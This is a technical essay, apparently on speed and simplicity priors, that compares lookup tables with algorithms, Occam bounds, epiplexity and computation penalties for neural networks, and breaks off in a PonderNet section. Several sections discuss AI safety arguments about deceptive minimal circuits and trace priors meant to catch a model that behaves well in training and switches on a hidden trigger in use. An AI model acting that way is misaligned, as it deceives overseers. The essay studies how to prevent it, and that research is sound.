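Suppose the lookup table stores each training example as a 16-bit input and a 16-bit answer, and the instructions for searching it take 100 bits. The whole table program is then 196 bits long with three examples and 228 with four, so the algorithm is shorter once there are four or more. Kt complexity favours the algorithm from the same point, because running time adds only a few bits to either program.

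We could count fewer bits per example. *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* describes a pure-memorisation model in which the answers can't be compressed, each data point has its own small circuit, and a yes-or-no answer takes about one bit. A 16-bit product then takes 16 bits, half of our figure, because the model leaves out the bits for storing the input. This is reasonable when the program may return anything on inputs outside the training set, since it then doesn't have to recognise the training inputs. With this count, the break-even point rises from three examples to six.

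By circuit size, the table wins for somewhat more examples. Recognising one 16-bit input takes 15 gates, and switching on the 1s in its answer takes about seven more, so 14 examples need about 308 gates and 15 need about 330. A cleverer circuit could share gates between examples, but 320 gates can't hold more than 440 patternless answers. Each gate in a circuit that size takes about 22 bits to describe (four for its operation and nine for each of its two inputs), so the whole circuit takes about 7,040 bits. The break-even point is therefore between 14 and 440 examples.

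Time and depth give a different result. Blank cells add nothing to a penalty on time alone, so the program can keep all 65,536 cells, fill in only the $m$ it needs and still answer in three steps. Even if it has to search a sorted list, taking three steps per comparison and two to set up, it is faster than the algorithm for up to 4,095 examples. By depth, 1,000 examples need 14 layers, four to recognise them and ten to combine the results, while the multiplier needs 23.

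| Measure | Number of training examples for which the table is favoured |
|---|---|
| Description length | Up to 3, or 6 at the cheaper price |
| Kt cost | Up to 3, or 6 at the cheaper price |
| Circuit size | Up to a number between 14 and 440 |
| Random-access time, direct addressing | Any number |
| Circuit depth | Any number |

With 1,000 training examples, a prior that penalises length, Kt or circuit size favours the multiplier, while one that penalises time or depth favours a table with no answers for the other 64,536 pairs.

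### Programs between the table and the algorithm

Under a penalty on both length and time, there is usually an option between storing everything and storing nothing. Children who learn long multiplication memorise the products of single digits and work out the rest. A program can do the same with 4-bit digits. It stores 256 products of eight bits each, looks up four of them for every multiplication, and shifts and adds the results. We count 21 steps and 2,248 bits, 200 of them for the instructions.

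Another method uses the identity

$$ab = \left\lfloor \frac{(a+b)^2}{4} \right\rfloor - \left\lfloor \frac{(a-b)^2}{4} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 7 and 5, it gives 36 − 1 = 35. The sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, so the program needs a table of only 511 quarter-squares. It takes about six steps: an addition, two subtractions, a step to drop any minus sign and two fetches. With 100 bits of instructions, its length is 8,276 bits.

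If we charge a fixed number of bits per step, each of the four programs is the cheapest over some range.

| Program | Length | Steps | Cheapest when a step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 200 bits | 40 | Less than 108 bits |
| Table of digit products | 2,248 bits | 21 | 108 to 402 bits |
| Table of quarter-squares | 8,276 bits | 6 | 402 to about 347,000 bits |
| Full table | 1,048,626 bits | 3 | More than about 347,000 bits |

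The full table beats the algorithm at the other extreme from about 28,300 bits per step, but it needs a penalty 12 times as high to beat the quarter-squares program. A break-even calculation that leaves out the intermediate programs can therefore greatly overestimate how readily a prior will favour storing everything. It can also miss that some storage becomes worthwhile at a much lower penalty, here 108 bits per step.

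Precomputed constants are a simpler solution similar to a lookup table. If the second number is always 10, the program can shift the first number left by three places, shift the original number left by one place, and add the results. The program no longer contains a multiplier, and its three steps are as fast as the full table.

Heuristics in games are harder to assess because they mix storage with calculation. A program that plays Go by examining continuations is short but too slow to play well, like the chess program in the first section. A program with learned rules for judging positions is much longer but plays far better in the same time. The rules store a compressed form of what a longer search would have found. This makes the program more like a lookup table, but the rules still cover positions that never came up in training. A moderate penalty on time can therefore improve a program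 for a complex task, even though a penalty on time alone would reduce it to a table.

### Would a table beat a program that learns?

AI safety researchers have argued about a harder version of the multiplication example, in which the algorithm is itself a learning algorithm. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger considers tasks such as classifying an image using training data supplied with it. He argues that the smallest circuit for many such tasks would plausibly train a model on that data and then run it. His further argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive depends on this premise.

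Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to the premise. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write down a direct program for recognising images, but that such a program would be faster. He also pointed out that the hope of removing deception with a speed penalty depends on the fastest program doing no unnecessary computation. By the same reasoning, that program would already contain a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, instead of searching for one.

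In the extreme case, that result is what Shah calls a giant lookup table. He noted that the table only has to store one sequence of actions if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state. A hundred moves with four options each take 200 bits. If each move can have two random outcomes, there are $2^{100}$ possible histories, too many to store in a table. Shah thought a program could still store answers at a higher level of abstraction, or work out which task it faces and then run a stored policy for it.

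Hubinger had partly anticipated this in a footnote. He accepts that the smallest circuit will probably be a lookup table at first. But the table grows with every problem, while a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of time per problem, so with enough problems the learner needs less computation. In his reply to Shah, he added that a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, which rules out a giant table. Even if only speed counted, he expected the table to lose for large enough sets of tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill, and looking up the answer in a huge table could take a long time.

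The break-even formulas show where the footnote applies. Suppose the learner's circuit has a million gates and each stored problem adds 1,000 gates to the table. The learner's circuit is then smaller once there are more than 1,000 problems. If we measure depth instead, suppose the learner is 1,000 layers deep and the table gets one layer deeper whenever the number of problems doubles. The break-even point is on the order of $2^{1,000}$ problems, more than any training process could supply. Hubinger's reply works for circuit size, the measure the post is about, but it gives no practical protection under a depth penalty.

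Shah first argued that the two measures could agree. A Turing machine could read its input as the description of a circuit and evaluate the gates one at a time. Its running time would be proportional to the number of gates, so the fastest program on that machine would be the smallest circuit. He later withdrew the argument because the existence of such a machine doesn't make it typical, and he accepted that the smallest circuit and the fastest program are different. He also agreed that a lookup table can't be the fastest solution for infinitely many inputs.

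He didn't accept that the winner would be a learning algorithm. Real programs only face finitely many inputs, and even for an infinite set he expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. In his view, one resorts to learning when one doesn't know enough to write those heuristics down.

Hubinger's example of convex functions can support either side. For functions of the form $ax^2 + bx + c$ with positive $a$, the lowest point is at $-b/(2a)$, so a program can calculate it in a few steps without any search. Arbitrary convex functions have no such formula, so a repeated search is much more plausible. The argument that the table loses is sound for circuit size, but showing that a learner wins also requires ruling out every program between the table and the learner. Neither Hubinger nor Shah did that calculation for a realistic set of tasks.

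### When a minimal circuit memorises a search

A year later, a similar exchange produced an explicit threshold. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski had argued that the word "optimiser" covers both selection and control. In 2020 he was asking whether trained models search through options (selection) or steer by simple rules, as a thermostat does (control). He thought at first that a minimal circuit would never search, but would store something close to the search's output, compressed where possible. Vanessa Kosoy, whose example of a harmful minimal circuit he had been discussing, replied that a circuit of size $O(t^2)$ can simulate a Turing machine for $t$ steps. Running the search could therefore take a much smaller circuit than storing its results.

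Demski concluded that the minimal circuit stores a search's results in a table if the search takes more than exponential time in the input length $n$, and runs the search if it takes less. He reasoned that a table of all $2^n$ answers is also exponentially large, so the two are roughly tied when the search takes exponential time.

This is right as a rough guide, but the rate of the exponential matters. The bound Kosoy used is also looser than it has to be, since the general method that Beame describes needs only about $t \log t$ gates. For a one-bit answer, a table of all inputs of $n$ bits takes about $2^n/n$ gates. If we ignore constant factors, running the search is cheaper only if

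$$t \log t < \frac{2^n}{n}.$$

For 20-bit inputs, the right-hand side is about 52,000 gates, which is enough to simulate about 4,300 steps, or only 229 with the $t^2$ bound. A search that tries all $2^{20}$ possibilities would take about 21 million gates to simulate, 400 times as many as the table. A search that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps is also exponential, but for 20-bit inputs it takes only 1,024 steps and needs about 10,000 gates, fewer than the table.

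A bigger correction is needed when most inputs never occur. Demski's threshold assumes a table of every possible input, but a circuit selected on training data needs only the ones in the data. If there are $m$ of them, recognising each takes about $n$ gates, so the table takes about $mn$ gates and the condition becomes

$$t \log t < mn.$$

Suppose the inputs have 60 bits but only 1,000 of them occur. The table then takes about 60,000 gates, which is fewer than are needed to simulate any search that takes more than about 4,900 steps. That threshold is far below exponential in the input length, since $2^{60}$ is about a billion billion. With a million examples, the threshold rises to nearly three million steps. The result depends mainly on how the search's running time compares with the number of examples, and the length of the input has only a small effect.

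Both conditions compare a table with a generic simulation. The smallest circuit may be smaller than either, for example because it uses a shortcut that the search doesn't. So even if a search is below the threshold, the smallest circuit may not contain it. We can conclude only that a plain table isn't the smallest option.

### Trace priors

Adam Jermyn, another AI safety researcher, proposed training trace priors, which depend on what a circuit's gates do during training. His simplest version, the one-gate trace prior, penalises a circuit for every gate whose output never changes on the training data. The penalty is meant to remove parts that training never tested. A model that behaves well in training and badly in use needs something to trigger the switch. In the simplest case, this is a gate that always outputs "false" in training and "true" afterwards.

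This prior and a depth penalty both favour precomputed constants. Jermyn's example is a many-particle simulator in which two particles interact only under some condition, such as being close together. If some pairs never interact in the training data, both priors favour a simulator that leaves those interactions out. The same happens with our multiplier if the training data contain only numbers below 16. The top four bits of each number are then always 0, so 48 of the 64 AND gates always output 0. Removing them and the adders they feed leaves a 4-bit multiplier with 64 gates instead of 320. This smaller circuit is still an algorithm, but it gives wrong answers for larger numbers.

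The two priors differ on constants that can be calculated without adding depth. A circuit ten layers deep can calculate a constant in its first nine layers, in parallel with everything else, and use it in the last. The depth is still ten, so a depth penalty gives no reason to remove the calculation. The one-gate trace prior favours replacing the calculation with a stored constant, because the calculation's gates never change.

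They also differ on lookup tables. A depth penalty favours storing the results of any long calculation for all the instances seen in training. The one-gate trace prior doesn't penalise depth, so a calculation can be any length, provided the output of each gate changes during training. This removes one reason for building a table but doesn't rule one out. In a table of 1,000 training examples, the gate that recognises an example outputs 1 for that example and 0 for the others, so it meets the condition. The prior needs another penalty, for example on circuit size, to favour either the table or the multiplier.

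Jermyn also considered priors that favour circuits in which groups of gates produce many combinations of outputs about equally often. A table does badly under these priors because each of its 1,000 recognising gates outputs 1 on only a thousandth of the examples, and no two ever output 1 together. But algorithms also have combinations that never occur. The two outputs of a half adder are never both 1, and a circuit that does the same calculation twice always gets matching results, so these priors also penalise useful redundancy.

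The number of combinations to check is another problem. The 320-gate multiplier has 51,040 pairs of gates, 5.4 million groups of three and about 27 billion groups of five. Jermyn suggested compressing the state of the whole circuit into a few numbers and checking how much of that smaller space training covers. This takes far less computation, but the compression may leave out the very parts that training never reached.

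## Predicting what the favoured program does on new inputs

Two programs that both fit the training data can behave differently on new inputs, and a penalty on computation tends to favour the one that leaves out whatever training never used. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger gives two examples of such programs that are not complete lookup tables. One is a program with a loop written out for only as many rounds as training needed. The other is a simulation of bouncing spheres that checks only the kinds of collision that happened in training. The figures we use for these examples are our own.

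### A loop written out for eight rounds

Suppose a program has to add up a list of numbers, and no list in the training data has more than eight numbers. A general program uses a loop. It takes three steps for each number: it tests whether any are left, adds the next one and jumps back. One last test ends the loop, so a list of eight takes 25 steps. Another program has no loop and simply adds each of the first eight cells of the list, which always takes eight steps. If unused cells hold 0, it gives the right total for shorter lists too.

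On a list of nine numbers, the second program returns the total of the first eight, so it does not generalise to longer lists. Unlike a lookup table, it can still add numbers that never appeared in training.

Suppose the loop takes 40 bits and each addition takes 10. Writing out the eight additions then takes 40 more bits than the loop and saves 17 steps on the longest lists. A worst-case penalty favours the written-out version if it adds more than about 2.4 bits per step. Kt favours the loop by 38 bits, because running three times as fast saves less than two bits.

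Hubinger says of his own example that it is unclear how bad the problem is, given sufficiently varied data and a reasonable mixture of penalties on time and length. Both conditions matter in our example. If the longest training list has $N$ numbers, the program that writes out the additions is $10N - 40$ bits longer than the loop and takes $2N + 1$ fewer steps. At four bits per step, the prior favours the loop once training includes a list of 23 or more numbers. At five or more bits per step, it favours the written-out version however long the lists are, so more varied data only makes that version longer. Under Kt, a list of five numbers is enough for the prior to favour the loop.

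### Spheres that collide only with their neighbours

The other example resembles Jermyn's particle simulator. Perfect spheres bounce in a fixed cube, and during training most of them collide only with their close neighbours. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs, and a general program checks every pair at every moment. If each sphere only hits six others, a program with a fixed list of 300 pairs makes about a sixteenth as many checks. This program fails once the spheres mix, because spheres pass through each other if their pair isn't on the list.

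A simplicity prior favours the general program, because restricting it to neighbours takes extra code. If the spheres' numbers follow their starting positions, a condition of, say, 30 bits could pick out the neighbours. Kt still favours the general program, because a sixteenfold speed-up lowers Kt by only four bits. A penalty of even a hundredth of a bit per check favours the list.

Hubinger says the restricted program would still generalise to some extent. Under a circuit-size prior, it should handle collisions at new positions within a local region, and it should learn the whole problem if the training data has enough mixing. He adds that the fair comparison is with other priors we could use, which excludes an exact simplicity prior.

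How much mixing is enough depends on whether there is a fast general method. Here, a program can divide the cube into cells about as wide as a sphere and compare only spheres currently in the same or adjacent cells, without missing any collisions. Suppose updating the cells takes 100 steps and making the comparisons takes 300. The fixed list is faster while it has 300 pairs, but each new pair that collides in training adds a check. Once the list has more than 400 pairs, even a penalty on time alone favours the general method. In our example of adding lists, no general method is faster than the loop, so a high penalty per step never selects a program that can add longer lists.

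### The Occam bound

There is a theorem that limits how often a program that fits its data can be wrong on new inputs. Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest program that fits the observations is also an efficient method for learning. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a version that works for any prior, provided we fix the prior before seeing the data. With a weight of $2^{-|p|}$ for a program of $|p|$ bits that fits all $m$ examples, it becomes

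$$\text{error} \le \frac{|p| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The error is the probability that the program is wrong on a new input from the same source, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

To prove the bound, we start with a program $p$ whose error is more than $\varepsilon$. It fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. We want the probability that any such program fits the examples to be at most $\delta$, so we allow each program a probability of $\delta \, 2^{-|p|}$, which is $\delta$ times its weight. The weights sum to at most 1, so these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ equal to $\delta \, 2^{-|p|}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

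With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a 100-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most about 7%. For a 1,000-bit table, the limit is about 70%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin.

Assuming a table of 1,000 bits is also generous, because it allows one bit for each answer and none for the input. In a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani (1994) count $n + 1$ bits per example for a table that stores $n$-bit inputs with their answers and returns an arbitrary answer for everything else. They remark that nobody would expect such a program to predict anything. For 20-bit inputs, this comes to 21 bits per example, so the right-hand side of the bound is above 14 for any number of examples.

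A guarantee requires a program much shorter than the data it reproduces. There are $2^{1,000}$ possible sets of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each has its own lookup table, so some table fits whatever the answers are. Fewer than one in $2^{899}$ of those sets can be reproduced by a program of 100 bits or less, so finding such a program is strong evidence of a real pattern.

*Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) gives a formula for how many examples we need if the program's length can grow with the number of examples. For an error of 5%, a ten-bit program needs about 280 examples. If the length in bits is ten times the square root of the number of examples, we need about 77,000. If it is ten times the number of examples to the power 0.9, we need more than $10^{24}$. A lookup table's length grows in proportion to the number of examples, which corresponds to the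 power 1, and in that case no number of examples is enough.

The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. The eight additions take 80 bits, so with 1,000 training lists the bound limits their error to about 6% on new lists of the same kind, and they actually make no errors on those. If the new lists are longer than the training lists, the theorem gives no guarantee, even for the loop. The loop gets them right because we happened to want a total, which a short program can compute without a limit of eight items.

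### How much of the guarantee a time penalty costs

Langford's bound holds for all programs at once, so it still applies when we use a time penalty to choose the program. Suppose a 100-bit rule that takes a million steps fits the data. Its Kt score is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, or about 120 bits. Any program that a Kt penalty selects instead has a score no higher than this, so it is at most about 120 bits long. Its error is then at most about 9%, even if it stores some answers.

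The same reasoning works for other penalties. In the table, $t$ is the running time, and the guarantees are for 1,000 examples.

| Cost of a program | Longest program it could select | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert p\rvert$ (simplicity prior) | 100 bits | 7% |
| $2\lvert p\rvert + \log t$ (Schmidhuber's speed prior) | 110 bits | 8% |
| $\lvert p\rvert + \log t$ (Kt) | 120 bits | 9% |
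| $\lvert p\rvert + 10 \log t$ | 300 bits | 21% |
| $\lvert p\rvert + t$ (one bit per step) | About 1,000,100 bits | None |

A logarithmic penalty weakens the guarantee only slightly, much as Filan and colleagues found for sequence prediction. With a penalty of one bit per step, we would need nearly 14 million examples for a guarantee of 5%, compared with about 1,700 under Kt's logarithmic penalty. A penalty on circuit depth alone sets no useful limit on length, so it gives no guarantee.

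These are upper limits, and the actual error can be much lower. The 320-gate multiplier from the previous section takes about 7,040 bits to describe gate by gate. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% would need about 98,000 examples, which is more than the 65,536 possible pairs of numbers, even though the circuit multiplies every pair correctly. Langford proves that nobody can improve the bound much in general without more information about the problem, but he also says bounds of this type are often too loose to use. They don't explain double descent, for instance, where the error of a neural network falls again as it grows beyond the size that first fits the data.

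### Few programs or simple programs

The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), he argues that the proof works because there are few short programs, and that their simplicity plays no part in it. Any other small set of programs would work, as long as we choose it before seeing the data.

His example is a set of very complicated rules, taken from an ordered list of all rules. The set contains only the rules whose position in the list is $q^{q^q}$ for some prime $q$ up to the number of examples. For $q = 3$, the position is about 7.6 trillion, and for $q = 5$ it has more than 2,000 digits. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such primes, so the set has 168 rules. If one of them fits all the data, the same proof limits its error to about 0.8%, far below the limit for our 100-bit rule.

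But none of the 168 rules is likely to fit. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) make this point in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, in reply to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who had proposed searching only the most complex programs. To learn anything, we need a small set that contains a good program, and we usually don't know which set that is. A practical way to look is to start with the shortest program and try longer ones until one fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem doesn't show that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

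Running time alone can't play the same role. If unread code adds no running time, the fast programs include a separate lookup table for every possible set of answers. A search in order of speed therefore almost immediately finds a table that fits the data, whether or not the data have a pattern.

### Filtering out programs that fail a test

In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Colognese suggests keeping the speed prior despite the risk of lookup tables, and checking during training that the program generalises, for example by testing it on other distributions of inputs. The prior would then favour the fastest program that also passes these checks.

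A commenter objected that this doesn't address the main difficulty. If we generate many table-like programs and reject those that fail the test, most of those left will be the same tables with a few more entries, since that is the smallest change that lets them pass.

The objection is correct if we apply the filter to all programs. The survivors are then the programs that fit both the training set and the test set, so the filter has the same effect as adding the test set to the training data. If each table entry adds to a program's penalty, the extra entries may lead the prior to favour an algorithm. Under a depth penalty, they hardly matter. In the multiplication example, a table of 1,000 products has 14 layers and a table of 1,100 has 15, while the multiplier has 23. In the list example, testing on lists of nine to sixteen numbers rules out the program that writes out eight additions. But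 if the penalty is more than five bits per step, the fastest survivors write out sixteen additions, and they fail on a list of seventeen numbers.

A test set is much more informative if we use it once, on a program chosen without it. Langford's bound for this case doesn't depend on the program's length. If the program makes no errors on 100 fresh examples, its error rate is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. A table that guesses the answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions would make no errors with probability $2^{-100}$. The bound rises slowly with the number of programs we test. If we test 20 programs and one makes no errors, its error rate is at most 6%, with the same confidence.

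We could therefore use the test to choose the penalty rate. Using only the training data, we would select one program at each of 20 rates, then keep one that passes the test. With training lists of up to eight numbers, every rate above 2.4 bits per step selects the eight additions, which fail on longer lists. Lower rates select the loop, which passes. This use of the test can't add entries to a table, because it only compares 20 finished programs. The test still covers only the kinds of input we thought to include.

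### When storing answers is right

Some answers follow no rule, so a program has to store them. The past tense of most English verbs ends in "-ed", but no rule produces "went" from "go". A good program for past tenses combines a rule with a table of exceptions, and it gets most new verbs right because they follow the rule.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe a 1990 result of Board and Pitt about classes of problem in which adding a list of exceptions to a program gives another program in the class. For these classes, being able to learn efficiently is equivalent to being able to find programs that are short compared with the data. For example, if a learned rule is wrong on 10 of 1,000 examples with 20-bit inputs, a table of corrections takes about 210 bits, while a table of all the examples would take 21,000.

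A stored exception is useful only if that case comes up again. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman studied data in which a large share of the inputs belongs to many rare cases, so many cases appear only once in training. He showed that a learner that fails to fit these examples makes more errors than necessary on new data. The excess is at least the number of once-seen examples it gets wrong, multiplied by the expected frequency of a case that has appeared once.

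Suppose half of all inputs follow a rule. The other half consists of 500 unrelated cases, each with a yes-or-no answer and a frequency of one in 1,000. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of these cases appear exactly once. A learner that doesn't store those 184 has to guess when they recur and will be wrong about half the time, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error. If there were instead 500 million cases, each with a frequency of one in a billion, storing the 500 or so that appeared in training would prevent less than one error per million new inputs.

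A learner usually can't tell from a single appearance how often a case will recur. Feldman's result therefore depends on the data having a long tail, so that a case seen once in 1,000 examples has a reasonable chance of having a true frequency of around one in 1,000.

Storing the 184 cases clearly reduces the error, but it takes almost 4,000 bits, too many for the Occam bound to give any guarantee from 1,000 examples. The theorem guarantees that compression works, but it doesn't rule out other ways of predicting well.

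A penalty on computation has little influence on these cases, because any program that fits all the data has to store them. It does affect how the favoured program handles the other half of the inputs. Once there are enough examples, a Kt penalty favours a program that computes those with the rule, whereas a penalty on time alone may favour one that stores them as well. Both programs give the same outputs on the training data, but only the one with the rule gets new inputs of that kind right.

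### Does the world favour short programs or fast ones?

Another comment on Colognese's post raises the more general worry that a prior generalises worse the further it departs from a simplicity prior. The worry rests on an account in which neural networks generalise because training approximates random sampling from a simplicity prior, and this works because the world itself is biased towards simplicity. Someone disputed in a reply that the world has a true distribution of this kind, and asked why speed priors work in theory if the argument is right.

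In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber supposes that the whole history of the universe is the output of a program drawn from his speed prior, which favours programs that are both short and fast. Truly random events would have no short description, so a program that reproduced them would have to list every outcome. He therefore predicts that apparently random events come from a pseudorandom generator, a short, fast program whose output looks random.

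One of Schmidhuber's examples is beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Physicists usually treat the moment of decay as random. He predicts that a simple rule governs it and may link neutrons that are far apart. In 2000 he suggested that there was no evidence for such a rule mainly because nobody had looked for it systematically. His prior also implies that the universe has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting 1,000 times longer than it has so far, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

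The prediction about randomness is hard to test. Schmidhuber admits that the second billion binary digits of π look random although a very short program prints them, and that there is no known limit on how long it would take to find the right program. The same difficulty arises with cryptographically strong generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to any observer limited to polynomial time, such a string contains almost as much unpredictable information as a truly random string of the same length, and almost no structure. Yet its Kt complexity is small, because the generator is short and fast.

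If beta decay came from such a generator, a speed prior would give the right explanation a large weight, but no feasible prediction method could use that explanation. The theorem applies to strong generators with long seeds. Physicists might still detect a weak generator, as Schmidhuber hopes.

In the lecture published by Serious Science, he adds that large-scale quantum computing won't work well, because it would require too much computation in parallel universes. He makes an exception for machines that simulate quantum systems. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes experiments with quantum processors on problems that are hard for classical computers. The experiments include simulations of quantum systems, so they don't contradict his prediction, which is mainly about universal machines that could break codes.

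Quantum mechanics was also Hubinger's counterexample in the first section, because it is short to state but slow to simulate. Many approximations give nearly the same results much faster, but he points out that we see no sign that nature uses them. He argues that the collapse of the wave function, in which a measurement produces a single outcome, is not such a shortcut, because collapse is only apparent and the universe computes every branch. This argument depends on the many-worlds interpretation. Schmidhuber rejects the idea that worlds split and treats each history as the output of a separate program.

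The force of the objection depends on how steeply the prior penalises running time. A direct simulation of 300 particles with two states each must track $2^{300}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the penalty is one bit per step, this program gets practically no weight. Under Kt, its running time adds only about 300 bits, or one per particle, so a fast approximation would get more weight only if its program were less than about 300 bits longer than the simulation's.

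The objection also depends on the machine used to count steps. A quantum computer can simulate many quantum systems in a number of steps polynomial in the number of particles. If the prior counts steps on such a machine, quantum mechanics is not especially slow to simulate, and much of the objection no longer applies.

Hubinger's exception for brains, and for other things selected to use energy efficiently, depends on energy efficiency and speed being closely linked. He describes the brain as having a large amount of accessible memory but running sequential steps very slowly, so that storing information takes few resources and long calculations take many. If a neuron takes about five milliseconds to respond, a decision made in half a second can involve only about 100 sequential steps.

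This argument is plausible, but it doesn't support every speed prior. Energy use depends on the total amount of work, which is closer to circuit size than to depth. Although a brain can store a lot, someone trying to predict its behaviour has to learn the relevant part from data, and a long program needs many examples under the Occam bound even if it runs quickly.

### Observers with limited computing power

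Even if a short, slow program generated the data, an observer may not have time to run it. The best program the observer can run in the time available can be longer. Finzi and colleagues introduce epiplexity, a measure of how much structure such an observer can learn.

Their definition starts with all programs that assign probabilities to data $X$ and run within a time limit $T$. Among these, $P^*$ is the program that minimises

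$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the program's length. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, so it penalises poor predictions. Epiplexity is the length of $P^*$. The second term's value at $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy, or the part that still looks random. This is the prior with a fixed time limit from the section on rates, except that it allows probabilities.

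For a string of coin tosses, a very short program does as well as any, so epiplexity is small and almost all the information counts as random. For a simple repeating pattern, epiplexity and random information are both small. Epiplexity is high for data with regularities that take a long program to describe.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 rounds under three equally short rules. One rule produced a periodic pattern, which the models learned quickly. Another produced output that looked completely random, and the models learned almost nothing. Under the third, called rule 54, the models kept improving with more computation, and the epiplexity was high.

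A further experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicts the final state directly with one that works through the intermediate states. With little computation, the direct model was better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. It had apparently learned to recognise patterns such as gliders, which move across the cells, and to predict what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly became better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. That model had probably found the short general rule, which takes more computation to run than a more limited observer has.

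The direct model resembles Hubinger's simulation of the spheres. It saves time by storing the results of collisions, so we expect it to go wrong when a new input contains a collision it hasn't learned. But an observer who can't run the general rule can realistically choose only between this program and a worse one.

Extra length can also come from missing information. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with sequences made from eight symbols, in which a table gives the probability of each symbol following another. They showed models only part of the table. The models learned both to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data never estimates anything. The models' epiplexity was higher than when they saw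 the whole table or none of it.

Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the observer's best program can be than the generating program, even if the observer has more time.

A longer program can still generalise well if there are enough data. By the Occam bound, a million-bit program that fits 100 million examples has an error of at most 0.7%. Finzi and colleagues also tested how well learned structure carries over to other tasks, by training models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and led to higher epiplexity. After further training, the models trained with the position first were much more accurate than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at chess puzzles.

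## Putting a computation penalty on a neural network

A neural network is also a program, made of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a fixed procedure that multiplies an input by them and adds up the results, layer by layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve a score, rather than choosing from a list of candidate programs, so a penalty on computation has to either limit the network in advance or change the score.

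### What we can limit or charge for

Colognese's post *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* starts from an ideal procedure called computational annealing. We set a very low limit on mean computation, look for a program that performs well within it, and raise the limit slowly until we find one. That program probably uses the least mean computation of any that perform well. The post's practical proposals replace "computation" with something we can control in a real network. The table adds two more options, depth and a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) of written reasoning.

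| What we limit or charge for | Closest cost measure | Which inputs count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Circuit size | Same cost on every input |
| Number of layers | Circuit depth | Same cost on every input |
| Fixed number of passes | Running time | Worst case |
| Mean number of passes | Running time | Average case |
| Early exit | Layers used | Average case |
| Reasoning tokens | Running time, written part only | Average case |

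To limit the number of weights, we can train a small network, then repeat with slightly larger networks, each trained from scratch, until one performs well. Colognese considers this approach doomed because of the retraining. If each network is 10% larger than the last and training compute is proportional to size, the whole series takes about 11 times as much compute as training the final network alone.

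Running the same network repeatedly avoids the retraining. Each pass's output becomes part of the next pass's input, so the network can use it as a scratchpad. We start with a few passes per task and add more as we continue to train the same network. The number of weights no longer measures running time, because ten passes use the same weights as one but take ten times as much computation. To penalise the average running time instead of the maximum, we can add a penalty for the mean number of passes, or train a second model to predict how many passes each task needs.

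For early exit, we attach an output layer to each hidden layer and change the score to favour early answers. If 80% of inputs leave a 12-layer network after layer 4 and the rest use every layer, the mean depth is 5.6 layers, but the maximum is still 12. The penalty has to apply during training. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) describes an earlier method that stops an existing network early only at evaluation time, which saves computation but can't change what the network has learned.

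Early exit also allows finer adjustments, since we can add computation one layer at a time instead of one pass at a time. With either method, we still have to choose how much to penalise each unit of computation. If the penalty is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the network can't do the computation the task needs.

None of these methods gives a pure speed prior. Colognese notes that ordinary training already seems to favour simple functions, so adding a computation penalty produces a mixture of a simplicity prior and a speed prior. This mixture may give some protection against lookup tables, but nobody directly sets how much weight each prior gets.

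### PonderNet

PonderNet charges for the number of passes in a form that gradient descent can use. At step $n$, the network takes the input $x$ and its own memory $h_n$. It returns an answer $\hat{y}_n$, an updated memory $h_{n+1}$ and a number $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of halting at this step if it has not halted before. The probability that it halts exactly at step $n$ is therefore

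$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

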